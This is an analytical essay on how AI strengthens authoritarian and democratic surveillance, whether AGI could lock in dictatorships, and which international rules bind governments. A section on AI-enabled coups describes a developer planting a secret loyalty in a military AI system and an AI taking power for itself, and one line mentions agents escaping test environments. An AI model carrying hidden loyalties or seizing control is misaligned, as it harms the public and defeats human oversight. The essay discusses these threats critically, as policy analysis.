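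The most serious allegations concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Investigative reporters found that it was wrong about 10 percent of the time, and that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was male. The military says its analysts verify that each target is lawful under international law. Elections offered little protection because the people Lavender could flag for killing had no vote in Israel.

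Amsterdam built a program called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud, but tests showed that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens or who had a non-Western nationality. The city dropped it after a series of audits, and officials cited test results showing that it did worse than the existing process. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that officials are known to have formally dismantled.

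That contrast matters because Sania and colleagues looked only for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later research. Finding the same weakness in London and Moscow therefore does not show that it does the same damage in both. The six cases, chosen partly because enough information existed in English, are enough to refute the claim that only authoritarian governments do this, but not to establish how common it is.

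Ryan and colleagues accept that AI has done real harm in democracies, but they attribute this mostly to neglect, weak oversight and commercial incentives, whereas they think the harm in China is deliberate. This seems broadly right as a comparison of systems, but it is too kind to some of the democratic cases, since an agency's use of an informal arrangement to get around a state privacy law is more than carelessness.

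### Should a rule name governments or acts?

Rules could target a type of government, for instance by forbidding companies to sell surveillance AI to autocracies. The same software can do very different harm depending on who controls it. Amsterdam's officials tested their program, disclosed the results and abandoned it, while a defendant in Shanghai cannot find out how the 206 System reached its recommendation. A government is also freer to repurpose a system when no court or election can intervene, as Moscow did when it used a fare-payment system to find protesters. Finally, a seller can check who will run a camera network, even though it cannot foresee every use.

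Such a rule raises the problem of who would keep the list of authoritarian governments. Even if countries agreed on a list, a ban would come too late for cameras installed before a country was added to the list, and it would not cover Lavender or Flock. The excluded governments could also easily reply that the rule targets them for who they are rather than what they do.

A rule could instead forbid any government to identify people in order to punish peaceful protest, to sort them by ethnicity for policing, or to detain them on a prediction alone. Such a rule would not require a list of governments, and it would cover a private network that does the state's work.

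Rules against specific acts are hard to write because the software does the same thing whether the police are searching for a kidnapper or a government critic. Such a rule has to refer to the purpose of the search, and a government can lie about that. Rules about procedure would be easier to check. For example, they could require governments to keep fare records separate from police records, or require police to get a court order before searching a face database, though a court order protects people only if the judge is free to refuse it.

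A prohibition should probably name acts rather than types of government, because the acts cause the harm. The type of government is still useful evidence when a seller or licensing office has to guess what a buyer will do.

A rule that bans an act can still exempt the people most likely to commit it. *AI Governance*, a critical opinion piece from Inter Press Service, points out that the European Union's AI Act bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces but lets police and immigration authorities use it. The Act also has a national-security exemption, a clause that excludes defence, intelligence or security uses from a rule. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data has a similar exemption that extends to law enforcement, so its limits on handling and sharing face data do not apply to the police who use Sfera. The government in the domestic case could sign a rule with such an exemption and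 keep reading its critics' messages by describing the whole programme as national security.

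## What artificial general intelligence would add

Facial recognition probably made Chinese police somewhat better at suppressing protest, but officers still had to make the arrests. AGI might remove that need. A government that could run its police, army and censorship without willing staff might stay in power permanently. If so, the harm from AI in authoritarian hands could be far greater than anything documented so far, and very hard to undo.

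### The lock-in argument

The argument has five steps:

1. Rulers need many people's cooperation. Police, soldiers, censors and officials carry out their orders, and workers pay for it all.
2. These people can refuse, quit or change sides, which limits what rulers dare to order.
3. AGI, with the help of robots and drones, could do their jobs.
4. A ruler who used it would no longer have to worry that people might refuse.
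5. Revolts, defections and botched successions would then stop ending regimes.

Amodei makes most of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that autocracies need people to carry out their orders and that people often limit how inhumane they will be, a constraint that autocracies run with AI would not face. He worries most about autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and an AI strategic adviser, which he calls a "virtual Bismarck". His company supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so he has a commercial interest in some of his conclusions, though he also lists AI companies among the possible culprits.

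Amodei envisions something more capable than AGI as defined here, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with the ability of Nobel Prize winners in many fields. In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he believed it would arrive within a year or two, though he cautioned that continued progress "is not certain".

The third step combines a claim about intellectual work with one about physical work. AGI could replace a censor or a clerk as soon as it existed, because their work is intellectual. To replace prison guards and soldiers, who also do physical work, a government would have to build and maintain a great many machines. That would take time and, at least at first, the cooperation of many people.

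### The Stasi with a language model

Surveillance used to need many people. By the usual estimates, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers in 1989, in a country of 16.4 million. That is one staff member for every 180 people, or one for every 59 if informers are included.

Even the Stasi had far too few people to read everything. If it had captured 10,000 words a day from each person, through letters, phone taps and hidden microphones, it would have had 164 billion words a day to read. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so the job would have taken almost 1.4 million readers, or one in 12 East Germans.

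A language model could do a first reading very cheaply. If a million tokens (word fragments, about four for every three words) cost 10 US cents to process, processing all the country's words would cost about $22,000 a day, or $8 million a year. That price is an assumption, but even at 100 times the price, the bill would be only about $50 per person per year. A few thousand technicians and analysts could probably run the system.

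The saving applies only to reading and listening. Stasi officers also interrogated prisoners, guarded buildings and checked passports, and informers disrupted opposition groups from inside. The regime had informers throughout the opposition, so it did not fall for lack of information. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen stood ready, but no clear order to attack came from Berlin and local leaders held them back. Automated reading would have made little difference that night, but an armed force that needed no human consent might have changed the outcome. Someone would still have had to order it to attack.

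### What exists and what is extrapolated

Cheap reading is close to what present systems can do. Most of the rest of the argument is a forecast.

| Task | What present systems show | What the lock-in argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Chinese police have announced language models that help analyse suspects' movements | AI that follows everyone's conversations and infers views they never express |
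| Propaganda | One model shifted voters' views considerably in an experiment without rival messages | Personal AI companions that shape most people's opinions over years |
| Armed force | Drones are central to the war in Ukraine but are not fully autonomous | Millions of drones that fight and police without soldiers |
| Cyber attack | AI-led attacks have taken place at large scale, including for state espionage, according to Amodei | AI that can break into any computer system |
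| AI research | AI writes nearly all the code for some engineers at Anthropic, according to Amodei | AI that designs and trains its own successors |

The government in the domestic case can find its critics with only the tools listed in the middle column of the surveillance row, but it could not achieve lock-in with them. It might come closer if someone released an AGI as an open-weight model, or if it seized a data centre that a foreign company had built on its territory. Amodei raises the second possibility.

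### Frightened people produce bad data

An AI system built to detect dissent has to learn what dissent looks like, but frightened people hide their dissent. Researchers call this the "authoritarian data problem". The more tightly a state represses speech, the less relevant data it has for training its algorithms (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with an experiment and a dataset on censorship in China. According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI was less accurate at censorship where past censorship and repression had been greater. The loss of accuracy was larger in crises, when people suddenly say what they think, so the software would be least accurate when the ruler most needed it. The title of Karpa's related study in Kazakhstan, *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, suggests that surveillance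 quiets better-informed people, whose opinions a worried government would especially want to know.

Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) argues that officials will also manipulate figures that affect their careers, and that machine learning cannot fix this because the problem is political.

Rare behavior is hard to predict, even with honest data. Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million are seriously plotting against the government, and a system catches 99 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 4,950 plotters and about 500,000 other people, so roughly 99 percent of those flagged are harmless. Officials could require stronger evidence before the system flags anyone, so that it wrongly flags 0.1 percent but catches only 70 percent of the plotters. It would then flag about 50,000 harmless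 people and miss 1,500 plotters. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, calls this choice "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argues that no amount of data or engineering will remove it.

But data from freer countries can fill some of the gaps, as Yang and Roberts point out in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, because a model can learn from foreigners what criticism of a government sounds like. AI could also read camera feeds and messages directly, without relying on officials' reports. Roberts accepts this in an interview with Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), and says AI might ease a ruler's "principal agent problem", the difficulty of relying on subordinates who have aims of their own. In the same interview, Jennifer Pan of Stanford University doubts that the net effect is clear, since the same models also produce far more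 text for the government to sort through.

AGI might also reduce false alarms by investigating all 500,000 suspects as carefully as a good detective would. This is extrapolation, and Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms and more computing power will not solve the data problem. But an AGI working like a detective could follow leads to new evidence, which a classifier trained on old posts cannot do, so it is hard to say how far results about such classifiers apply to AGI.

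The more serious weakness of the data objection is that regimes can survive very bad information. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this point in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and both Stalin and Mao ruled very securely while millions of their people starved. Frightened people who hide their opinions from the state also hide them from each other, which makes it harder for them to organise. Bad data would make a regime run by AGI clumsy and cruel, and might bring it down in a sudden crisis, but would not guarantee its fall.

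### Who controls the machines

A ruler who replaces people with AI must be able to rely on it. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to losing control of autonomous AI, much as even the strictest government cannot keep out a market crash or polluted air. His argument is about law and power in general, and he does not test it on police or military systems.

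Pan and Roberts found a smaller version of the problem. Pan asked DeepSeek about visiting the Great Wall, and when the conversation reached Mao Zedong, the application deleted all of it, including the ticket information. Roberts found that the model refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and got others wrong. If a police force used such a model to look for dissent, the model might avoid the subject. The state can easily fix that by running a version without the filters. Ensuring that a far more capable system does what its owner wants is a much harder technical problem, and nobody knows whether a dictator would solve it.

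Some people would also have to build and run the system, and any of them could become a rival. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI capable of replacing officials and soldiers could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power. A head of government could deploy AI loyal only to them. A developer could hide a secret loyalty in a system that the army later adopts. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

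Relying on AI for security could make a dictator vulnerable to fewer people, which counts partly against lock-in. A conspiracy among many of 91,000 secret policemen is hard to organise and easy to betray, whereas a dictator who depends on one AI system has to worry about the handful of people who can alter it. They could be harder to watch, because the people checking the system need the same expertise as those who might corrupt it.

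The ruler can respond by dividing access, so that no engineer can change the system alone, and by using separate AI systems to check each other. If these precautions fail and the chief engineer stages a coup, the ruler changes but the system stays in place, so the regime is just as locked in for the people under surveillance. An online comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that whoever seizes power this way must trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it, which would make it easier for the AI to take power for itself. An AI takeover would also end the dictatorship, but it would not be a good outcome.

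Coups of this kind could also start in a democracy. Amodei warns that because AI tools need so few people to operate them, a democratic government could use them to get around the safeguards that stop an army from being turned on its own people. This is another reason for rules to apply to specific acts rather than to types of government.

### When the state no longer needs workers

Automation could also turn people against the regime. Amodei said in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In a dictatorship, the unemployed might include the censors, clerks and police officers who had the most reason to defend the regime. They would also know how its institutions worked.

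But unemployment also takes away workers' leverage. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a government has to take some account of the people whose taxes fund it. States with large oil revenues already depend less on taxpayers. If a state owned the AGI and robots that produced most of its country's income, its rulers could ignore a strike or buy off the public with a small part of that income.

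Authoritarian governments might also try persuasion. Pan doubts that it would have large effects, because people's attention is limited and experiments leave out the many other messages people encounter. She and Roberts are more concerned about a few models becoming everyone's source of information. China can block foreign chatbots, so most people there use domestic ones that the law requires to censor. People in a dictatorship encounter fewer competing messages than voters in an election campaign, so Pan's argument is weaker there.

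Job losses are therefore most dangerous to the ruler during the changeover, when the staff know that machines will replace them but the machines still depend on them. A cautious ruler would keep paying the old security forces until the machines can operate without them.

### Succession

Caplan's view is useful because he took permanent dictatorship seriously long before today's AI systems existed, yet still thought that better surveillance would do little to cause it. He was writing about totalitarian regimes, a narrower category than authoritarian ones because they try to remake people's beliefs and behaviour. Nazi Germany ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course after Stalin and Mao died and were succeeded by leaders unwilling to go on as before. Caplan thinks the real threat to such a regime is the "closet sceptic" within the party, and ordinary surveillance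 rarely exposes a person who says all the right things.

Caplan thought that brain scans or genetic tests might expose officials who secretly disagree with the government, or that life-extending drugs might keep the same leader in office. The AI surveillance that Amodei fears could serve a similar purpose to the scans by inferring officials' disagreement even when nothing they say or do shows it. If that ever worked well, it would fill the main gap in Caplan's account. No present system is known to do it reliably, and good data would be very hard to get, since ambitious officials have the most practice at hiding their views.

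AGI might also help totalitarian regimes with what Caplan calls the totalitarian dilemma. Party elites lose faith when they see that people in freer countries are richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact, but then it cannot borrow foreign ideas and falls behind its rivals. If AGI could do a closed country's science, the country might keep up while staying closed. This is speculative, but better surveillance alone would not have this effect.

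Obedient AI would not be enough to preserve a regime after a change of ruler, because it would obey a reformer too. Some of the officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms attempted a coup against him in 1991. A reformer who inherited an automated state could order it to open the prisons. To prevent that, the current ruler would have to instruct the AI to disobey any successor who tried to liberalise, and accept the risk that it might one day disobey him. Lock-in through succession therefore needs an AI that can identify hidden sceptics and keep following a dead ruler's wishes, which is much more than step 3 requires.

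Caplan notes that authoritarian regimes have often lasted a long time without being totalitarian. AGI could do great harm without making them permanent. If it removed even one of the usual ways they end, many people would live under them for decades longer.

### From a lead to dominance

The threat to other countries depends on how much a great power could do with the world's most capable model. Amodei thinks that if one country's military controlled his "country of geniuses" and no other country had anything comparable, the contest would resemble a war between humans and mice. That country could break into power grids and military networks, design better drones and produce them more quickly, and plan its diplomacy around its rivals' weaknesses.

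Amodei is most worried about China. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds his argument strange because he concedes that the Chinese people are the likeliest victims of Chinese AI, yet wants to help the American government develop weapons. Fear of repression within China is compatible with fear of Chinese aggression abroad, but the two call for different remedies. American military strength might deter an attack on Taiwan but would do little for a dissident in Chengdu. Amodei himself warns that several powers could hold each other in check while each represses its own population.

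A lead matters more if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose two countries' systems both double in capability every six months and the leader is six months ahead. The leader's systems are then always twice as capable as the follower's. Now suppose that AI halves the doubling time to three months once it reaches a certain level. The leader's systems reach that level first and double twice more in the six months before the follower's get there, which makes them four times as capable. The follower then speeds up too, so the ratio stays at four and the lag is still six months.

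In this simple model, the leader pulls ahead in capability, but its lead in time stays the same. If each new generation sped up research again, the ratio would keep growing, which is the "runaway advantage" that Amodei fears. Whether that leads to dominance depends on what the leader can do in six months. It could probably carry out a cyber attack, but building an army of drones would probably take longer because it requires factories, metals and electricity. The leader might also sabotage the follower's research, which would lengthen the lag.

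### Would the lead be large or lasting?

Caplan doubted that a country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to reorder world politics, because modern communications would spread it. This objection is somewhat weaker now than in 2008, since a rival that learns how to train a frontier model still needs the chips to do it. But a rival that steals a finished model's parameters does not have to train it.

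The external case also requires the authoritarian great power to take the lead in AI, and for China that would mean overtaking the United States. Amodei puts China second to the United States in AI and several years behind in its ability to produce the most advanced chips in quantity. The United States also has far more AI computing capacity. That could change, and better algorithms can partly make up for fewer chips.

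Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt. Amodei suggests that AI might find and destroy missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches, though he admits that these methods may not be feasible. An attacker would also need to be nearly certain of success. If a defender had ten submarines at sea and AI gave the attacker an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, there would still be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would survive to retaliate, a risk few governments would accept.

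Amodei's better reply is that there may never be an obvious moment to retaliate. A country that gradually loses control of its networks and public debate has no single attack to answer with a missile. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons. A great power's neighbour without them would depend on an ally's promise to defend it, and the great power could pressure that ally too.

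## What existing international rules forbid and whom they bind

The proposal's third premise is that existing rules do not cover the harm. The domestic case, in which a government uses downloaded models to search messages and camera feeds for critics, is a good test because its facts are simple. The four questions for each instrument are whether it covers this act, whether it binds this government, whether it has an exemption the government could use, and who can complain.

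Some of the answers depend on the country. Suppose this government is outside Europe, has ratified the main global human-rights treaties, and belongs to the United Nations and to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Many authoritarian governments fit that description.

### The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) forbids "arbitrary or unlawful interference" with a person's privacy, home or correspondence, whether a clerk or a language model does the reading. The Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the treaty, interprets "arbitrary" to mean that interference can violate Article 17 even if national law permits it, so a government can't get around the rule by passing a surveillance law. Searching everyone's messages for critics, without suspecting anyone of a crime, is hard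 to defend under that standard. Jailing the critics found this way would also violate the Covenant's guarantee of free expression.

National law can conflict with human-rights law in democracies too. In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) discuss a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over whether AI companies must permit "all lawful use" of their products. They object that American law conflicts with human-rights standards, for example by letting agencies collect large volumes of Americans' data without a warrant when targeting foreigners abroad. Because the government writes domestic law, "all lawful use" would not rule out anything it wanted to do at home.

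More than 170 states have ratified the Covenant, including Russia and Iran. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not signed. The Covenant would bind the government in the domestic case as described, but not a Chinese government that did the same thing.

A government may suspend the right to privacy only in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation, and only as far as the situation strictly requires. It must also notify the other parties to the treaty. A standing programme to find critics would not qualify, although the government is the first to judge whether an emergency exists.

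A citizen can complain to the Human Rights Committee only if her government has accepted a separate protocol, and usually only after trying the national courts. Russia has accepted the protocol, but China, Iran, the United States and the United Kingdom have not. Governments can ignore the Committee's findings, which it calls "views". Another state can complain only if both states have accepted a procedure for doing so. No government has used that procedure, and governments have little reason to when the victims are another country's citizens.

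Citizens also need to know that their rights may have been violated before they can complain. Article 2 of the Covenant guarantees an effective remedy. In an interview with the American legal publication Lawfare, the legal scholar Mark Chinen linked Article 2 to the lack of transparency in automated decisions. If a model flags a woman's messages and the police later arrest her on another pretext, she may never learn of the flag or that she has grounds to complain.

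The Covenant is unusually hard to leave because it contains no right to withdraw. When North Korea tried to withdraw in 1997, the UN replied that it could not do so unless every other party agreed. By contrast, Russia's withdrawal from the European convention against torture took effect on 1 November 2026, a year after it gave notice, according to *Росія офіційно припинила участь у Європейській конвенції проти катувань* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news outlet Новини.LIVE. While Russia was a party, the convention's inspectors visited its prisons, including on ten trips to Chechnya and the North Caucasus between 2000 and 2017, but Russia let them publish only four of their reports.

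### UNESCO and the General Assembly

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) comes closest to naming the domestic misuse of AI. Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation* quotes it as stating that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". Social scoring means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them better or worse as a result.

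UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI says that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. All 193 UNESCO members adopted it on 23 November 2021, as AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) reported with approval. They included China but not the United States, which had left UNESCO. Governments could agree so widely because the text is voluntary. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* described it as a ban, but a recommendation creates no legal duty. UNESCO's spokeswoman for the text called social scoring and mass surveillance technologies invasive but did not name any country that used them. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for such surveillance.

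The Recommendation has no security exemption, and probably didn't need one to win support. Nobody can bring a complaint under it. But it gives a government's critics, at home and abroad, a sentence that the government endorsed, which is of some use where they are free to quote it.

The UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI are broad and vague. Its first general resolution on AI, adopted without a vote in March 2024, covers only non-military systems. It calls on states to stop using those that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". A government could easily answer that its software can be operated lawfully and that its own use is lawful. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that Resolutions 78/241, on autonomous weapons, and 79/239, on military AI, affirm that international law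 applies to military uses. None of these resolutions is binding.

In the Global Digital Compact, adopted in September 2024 alongside a wider Pact for the Future, governments promised that their surveillance laws would comply with international law. For surveillance at home, this repeats in non-binding form what the Covenant already requires. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the negotiations, said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that Western governments and campaigners had tended to treat AI as a human-rights issue, while many developing countries wanted to talk about access and economic growth. Some also suspected that "safety" was a way to keep AI from them, as they felt the non-proliferation treaty had kept nuclear technology from them. These worries are reasonable for a poor democracy, but they also make it easier for an authoritarian government to steer a text away from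 rights without having to defend surveillance.

In 2021 the UN human rights office recommended that states expressly ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law, and suspend the sale and use of high-risk ones. These measures would apply to sellers as well as police, but the office cannot make law, so its recommendations are not binding.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Its preamble opposes the use of AI "for repressive purposes", including unlawful surveillance and censorship, but the preamble only guides interpretation of the duties in the articles. The articles require each party to adopt measures that keep the AI activities of public authorities, and of private firms acting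 for them, consistent with its human-rights obligations (Council of Europe, 2024). This requirement would plausibly cover a government's repressive use of AI at home.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force, so it binds nobody as a treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories in autumn 2026, of which only the European Union has ratified. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. LexBlog explains that the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force at least three months after that. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

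Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), from a Hungarian business site, gives two reasons why ratification has been slow. The first is that ratifying takes longer than signing because it requires parliamentary votes and legal reviews. The second is that ratification would start the work of the Conference of the Parties, where governments would interpret the treaty and monitor how others carried it out. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the treaty "expressive hard law" because signatories get a reputation for supporting a binding treaty before it binds them. Signatories do have a small duty under the law of treaties not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose before ratifying it. China has the same duty under the Covenant.

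The government in the domestic case could probably keep its programme without leaving such a treaty. A party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", and the convention does not cover matters of national defence. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law as calling the convention's principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and questioning whether anyone could enforce them effectively.

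The security clause is slightly less permissive than it sounds, because it assumes that exempt activities will still respect international human-rights law. A party that uses it is therefore still bound by the Covenant, though the Covenant's complaints procedure is weak. The EU interprets the clause more favorably to governments. An EU text reproduced by EU Monitor treats national-security activities as outside the convention's scope and omits the human-rights condition where it describes the exclusion.

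The convention treats private firms more loosely than public authorities. Each party must address the risks that firms create, but may either apply the convention's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU have chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for national security and most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effect. "Exemptions" slightly overstates the private sector's freedom, since governments still have to do something, but they have wide discretion over what. This discretion doesn't matter much in the domestic case, because the state runs the system itself and any contractor would be acting on its behalf.

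The convention calls for procedural safeguards for complaints, but Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* finds that the convention's language mostly encourages and promotes, and seldom creates precise legal rights. A citizen would complain to her own country's authorities. The Conference of the Parties is not a court and cannot impose sanctions.

Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's scope makes sense only in light of where states negotiated it. For Council of Europe members, the treaty supplements the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a court. A non-member state could join the treaty with unanimous approval, but joining would not make it subject to that court.

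### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is regional law rather than a global agreement, but unlike the other texts, it lists specific prohibited practices and lets regulators fine offenders. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, using profiling alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, and indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or cameras to build databases. It also forbids using biometric data to infer a person's political opinions. Police may not identify people in public by matching faces in real time, except for listed purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

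The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices covers the camera surveillance in the domestic case better than the message searches. It doesn't prohibit searching people's messages for criticism, though other EU law protects private communications. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so a security service could avoid the list entirely. And the Act would not bind the government in that case, which is outside the EU.

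The EU AI Act binds Hungary, which V-Dem rates as an electoral autocracy. In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who took part. Whether that breaks the Act depends partly on when police match the faces, though the difference may matter little to the people identified. The Act's ban applies to matching in real time, while matching from recordings afterwards is a high-risk use that police may carry out under conditions.

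The Act contains no general ban on exports. Its duties apply to systems that companies sell or use in the EU, or whose output people use there. A European company could therefore build foreign police a camera system that it could not lawfully supply to police at home. A separate EU regulation requires an export licence for surveillance technology when the exporter knows that the buyer intends it for internal repression, but exporters may not know this or may not admit it. When anyone can download the software, there is no export for a licensing office to stop.

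| Instrument | Does it cover the act? | Does it bind this government? | Is there an exemption? | Who can complain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on Civil and Political Rights | Yes, as arbitrary interference with privacy | Yes, if it has ratified | Declared emergencies, within limits | Its citizens, if it has accepted the complaints protocol |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Yes, almost by name | No, the text is voluntary | None | Nobody |
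| Council of Europe convention | Probably | No, it is not in force and this government has not signed | National security and defence | Citizens, to their own authorities |
| EU AI Act | Partly: live face recognition, but not message searches | No, it applies in the EU | National security, defence and listed police uses | People in the EU, to a national regulator |
| General Assembly resolutions and Global Digital Compact | Only in general terms | No | None needed | Nobody |

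The government therefore breaks one binding rule, the Covenant, and disregards several non-binding ones. Copying UNESCO's sentence into a treaty would settle any doubt about what the Covenant covers, but it would not give anyone a better way to complain.

### What the new UN bodies may do

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The Panel reviews existing research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI and publishes a summary each year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Panel has reported that governments use AI for population-scale monitoring, but it cannot inspect servers or order anyone to switch them off.

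The Dialogue is a meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners compare approaches. It cannot adopt binding rules. Governments probably would not have created either body so quickly if it had been given more power.

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the Panel released its preliminary report there. Hickok and colleagues report that Secretary-General Guterres also announced a child-safety pledge, a network for building countries' AI skills, a fund for AI, and an initiative on environmental transparency. An authoritarian government could join all four without changing how it treats its critics. Hickok and colleagues are more hopeful and see the Panel and the Dialogue as signs of growing convergence on governance based on human rights. Governments are converging on the language, but a two-day meeting that cannot decide anything is weak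 evidence that they have accepted limits on themselves.

The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December 2026. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes the plenary as a way to build political support before the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. Guterres, who pushed for much of this work, leaves office between the two meetings.

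The most ambitious idea under discussion is a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed it in September 2026, a few days after 22 leaders issued a separate call for controls on frontier models. He suggested the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for verification. He wants to begin with cross-border incident reporting and scientific cooperation on comparable tests. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration asking the General Assembly to start negotiations.

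According to Biometric Update, such a convention would still have to settle whether countries would recognise each other's evaluations of models and whether an international body would have its own enforcement powers. A more basic problem for governing a state's use of AI at home is that these proposals grew out of worries about the most capable models and about AI agents that escaped their test environments. A government could run an ordinary downloaded model that does exactly what the police ask and still pass every safety test.

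### How one objection stops a weapons treaty

Autonomous weapons are a good test of whether the UN can move from discussion to a binding rule, because governments have had more than a decade to agree on one. Dwan dates the UN's interest to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, an expert appointed by the Human Rights Council, who warned that such weapons might target civilians. Talks began the next year under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that already restricts particularly cruel arms such as blinding lasers. Governments later set up a formal expert group and asked it to agree by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument before a review conference in 2026. Efforts to negotiate a binding treaty suffered a setback in autumn 2026, which Goldberg and Dwan discussed in their interview.

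Consensus in this forum means that no party formally objects. The chair circulates a draft, softens whatever delegations dispute, and finally asks whether anyone objects. Silence counts as agreement. A single objection can block the text or even the decision to begin negotiating one. This gives the most power to whichever delegation least wants a treaty. It can benefit from its veto without using it, because the others will weaken the draft to avoid an objection.

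Even without a determined opponent, unanimity is hard to reach among the treaty's roughly 130 parties. If each had only a 1 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that none objected would be about 27 percent (0.99^130). In reality, objections are not independent, and a few military powers account for most of the risk.

The General Assembly decides by majority, so it can act over objections, but its resolutions aren't binding. In December 2023 it adopted resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India among the four. A large majority can also write a treaty outside forums that require consensus, as supporters of banning landmines did in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but opponents then stay out. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. According to The Loop's *What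 the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, a UN effort on AI would probably meet similar difficulties.

Requiring consensus can obstruct a treaty, but it also has advantages. A weapons treaty without the main military powers may do little to change wars, and a state that has agreed to every word has less excuse for breaking it. However, the agreed text may add very little to existing law. For example, the instrument that Hickok and colleagues describe would prohibit autonomous weapons that do not comply with international humanitarian law (the law of war), but using those weapons is already illegal. A treaty could still be useful if it specified which designs do not comply, though states are likely to disagree about this.

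A treaty against domestic surveillance would face the same choice between consensus and majority vote, but the problem would be worse. Consensus would give a veto to every government that spies on its critics. A majority could adopt the treaty without those governments, but they would have little to gain by joining later. Countries that give up a weapon benefit when their rivals give it up too, while governments that stop spying on their critics would get no such benefit.

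### Do the rules bind only the well behaved?

Critics of global governance often claim that its rules bind mainly the governments least likely to break them. This claim fits the Council of Europe's convention well, since its signatories include Norway, Switzerland, Japan and Canada, but not China, Russia or Iran. It mostly fits the AI Act too, although the Act also binds Hungary, whose government is not among the least likely to break such rules.

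The Covenant binds many authoritarian governments, some of which ratified it decades ago, and they cannot lawfully withdraw from it. Authoritarian governments tend to accept rules that are general or unenforceable and to avoid rules that are both binding and specific to AI. Democracies also have practices worth restraining, as the London police systems and the data-sharing in the United States described earlier show.

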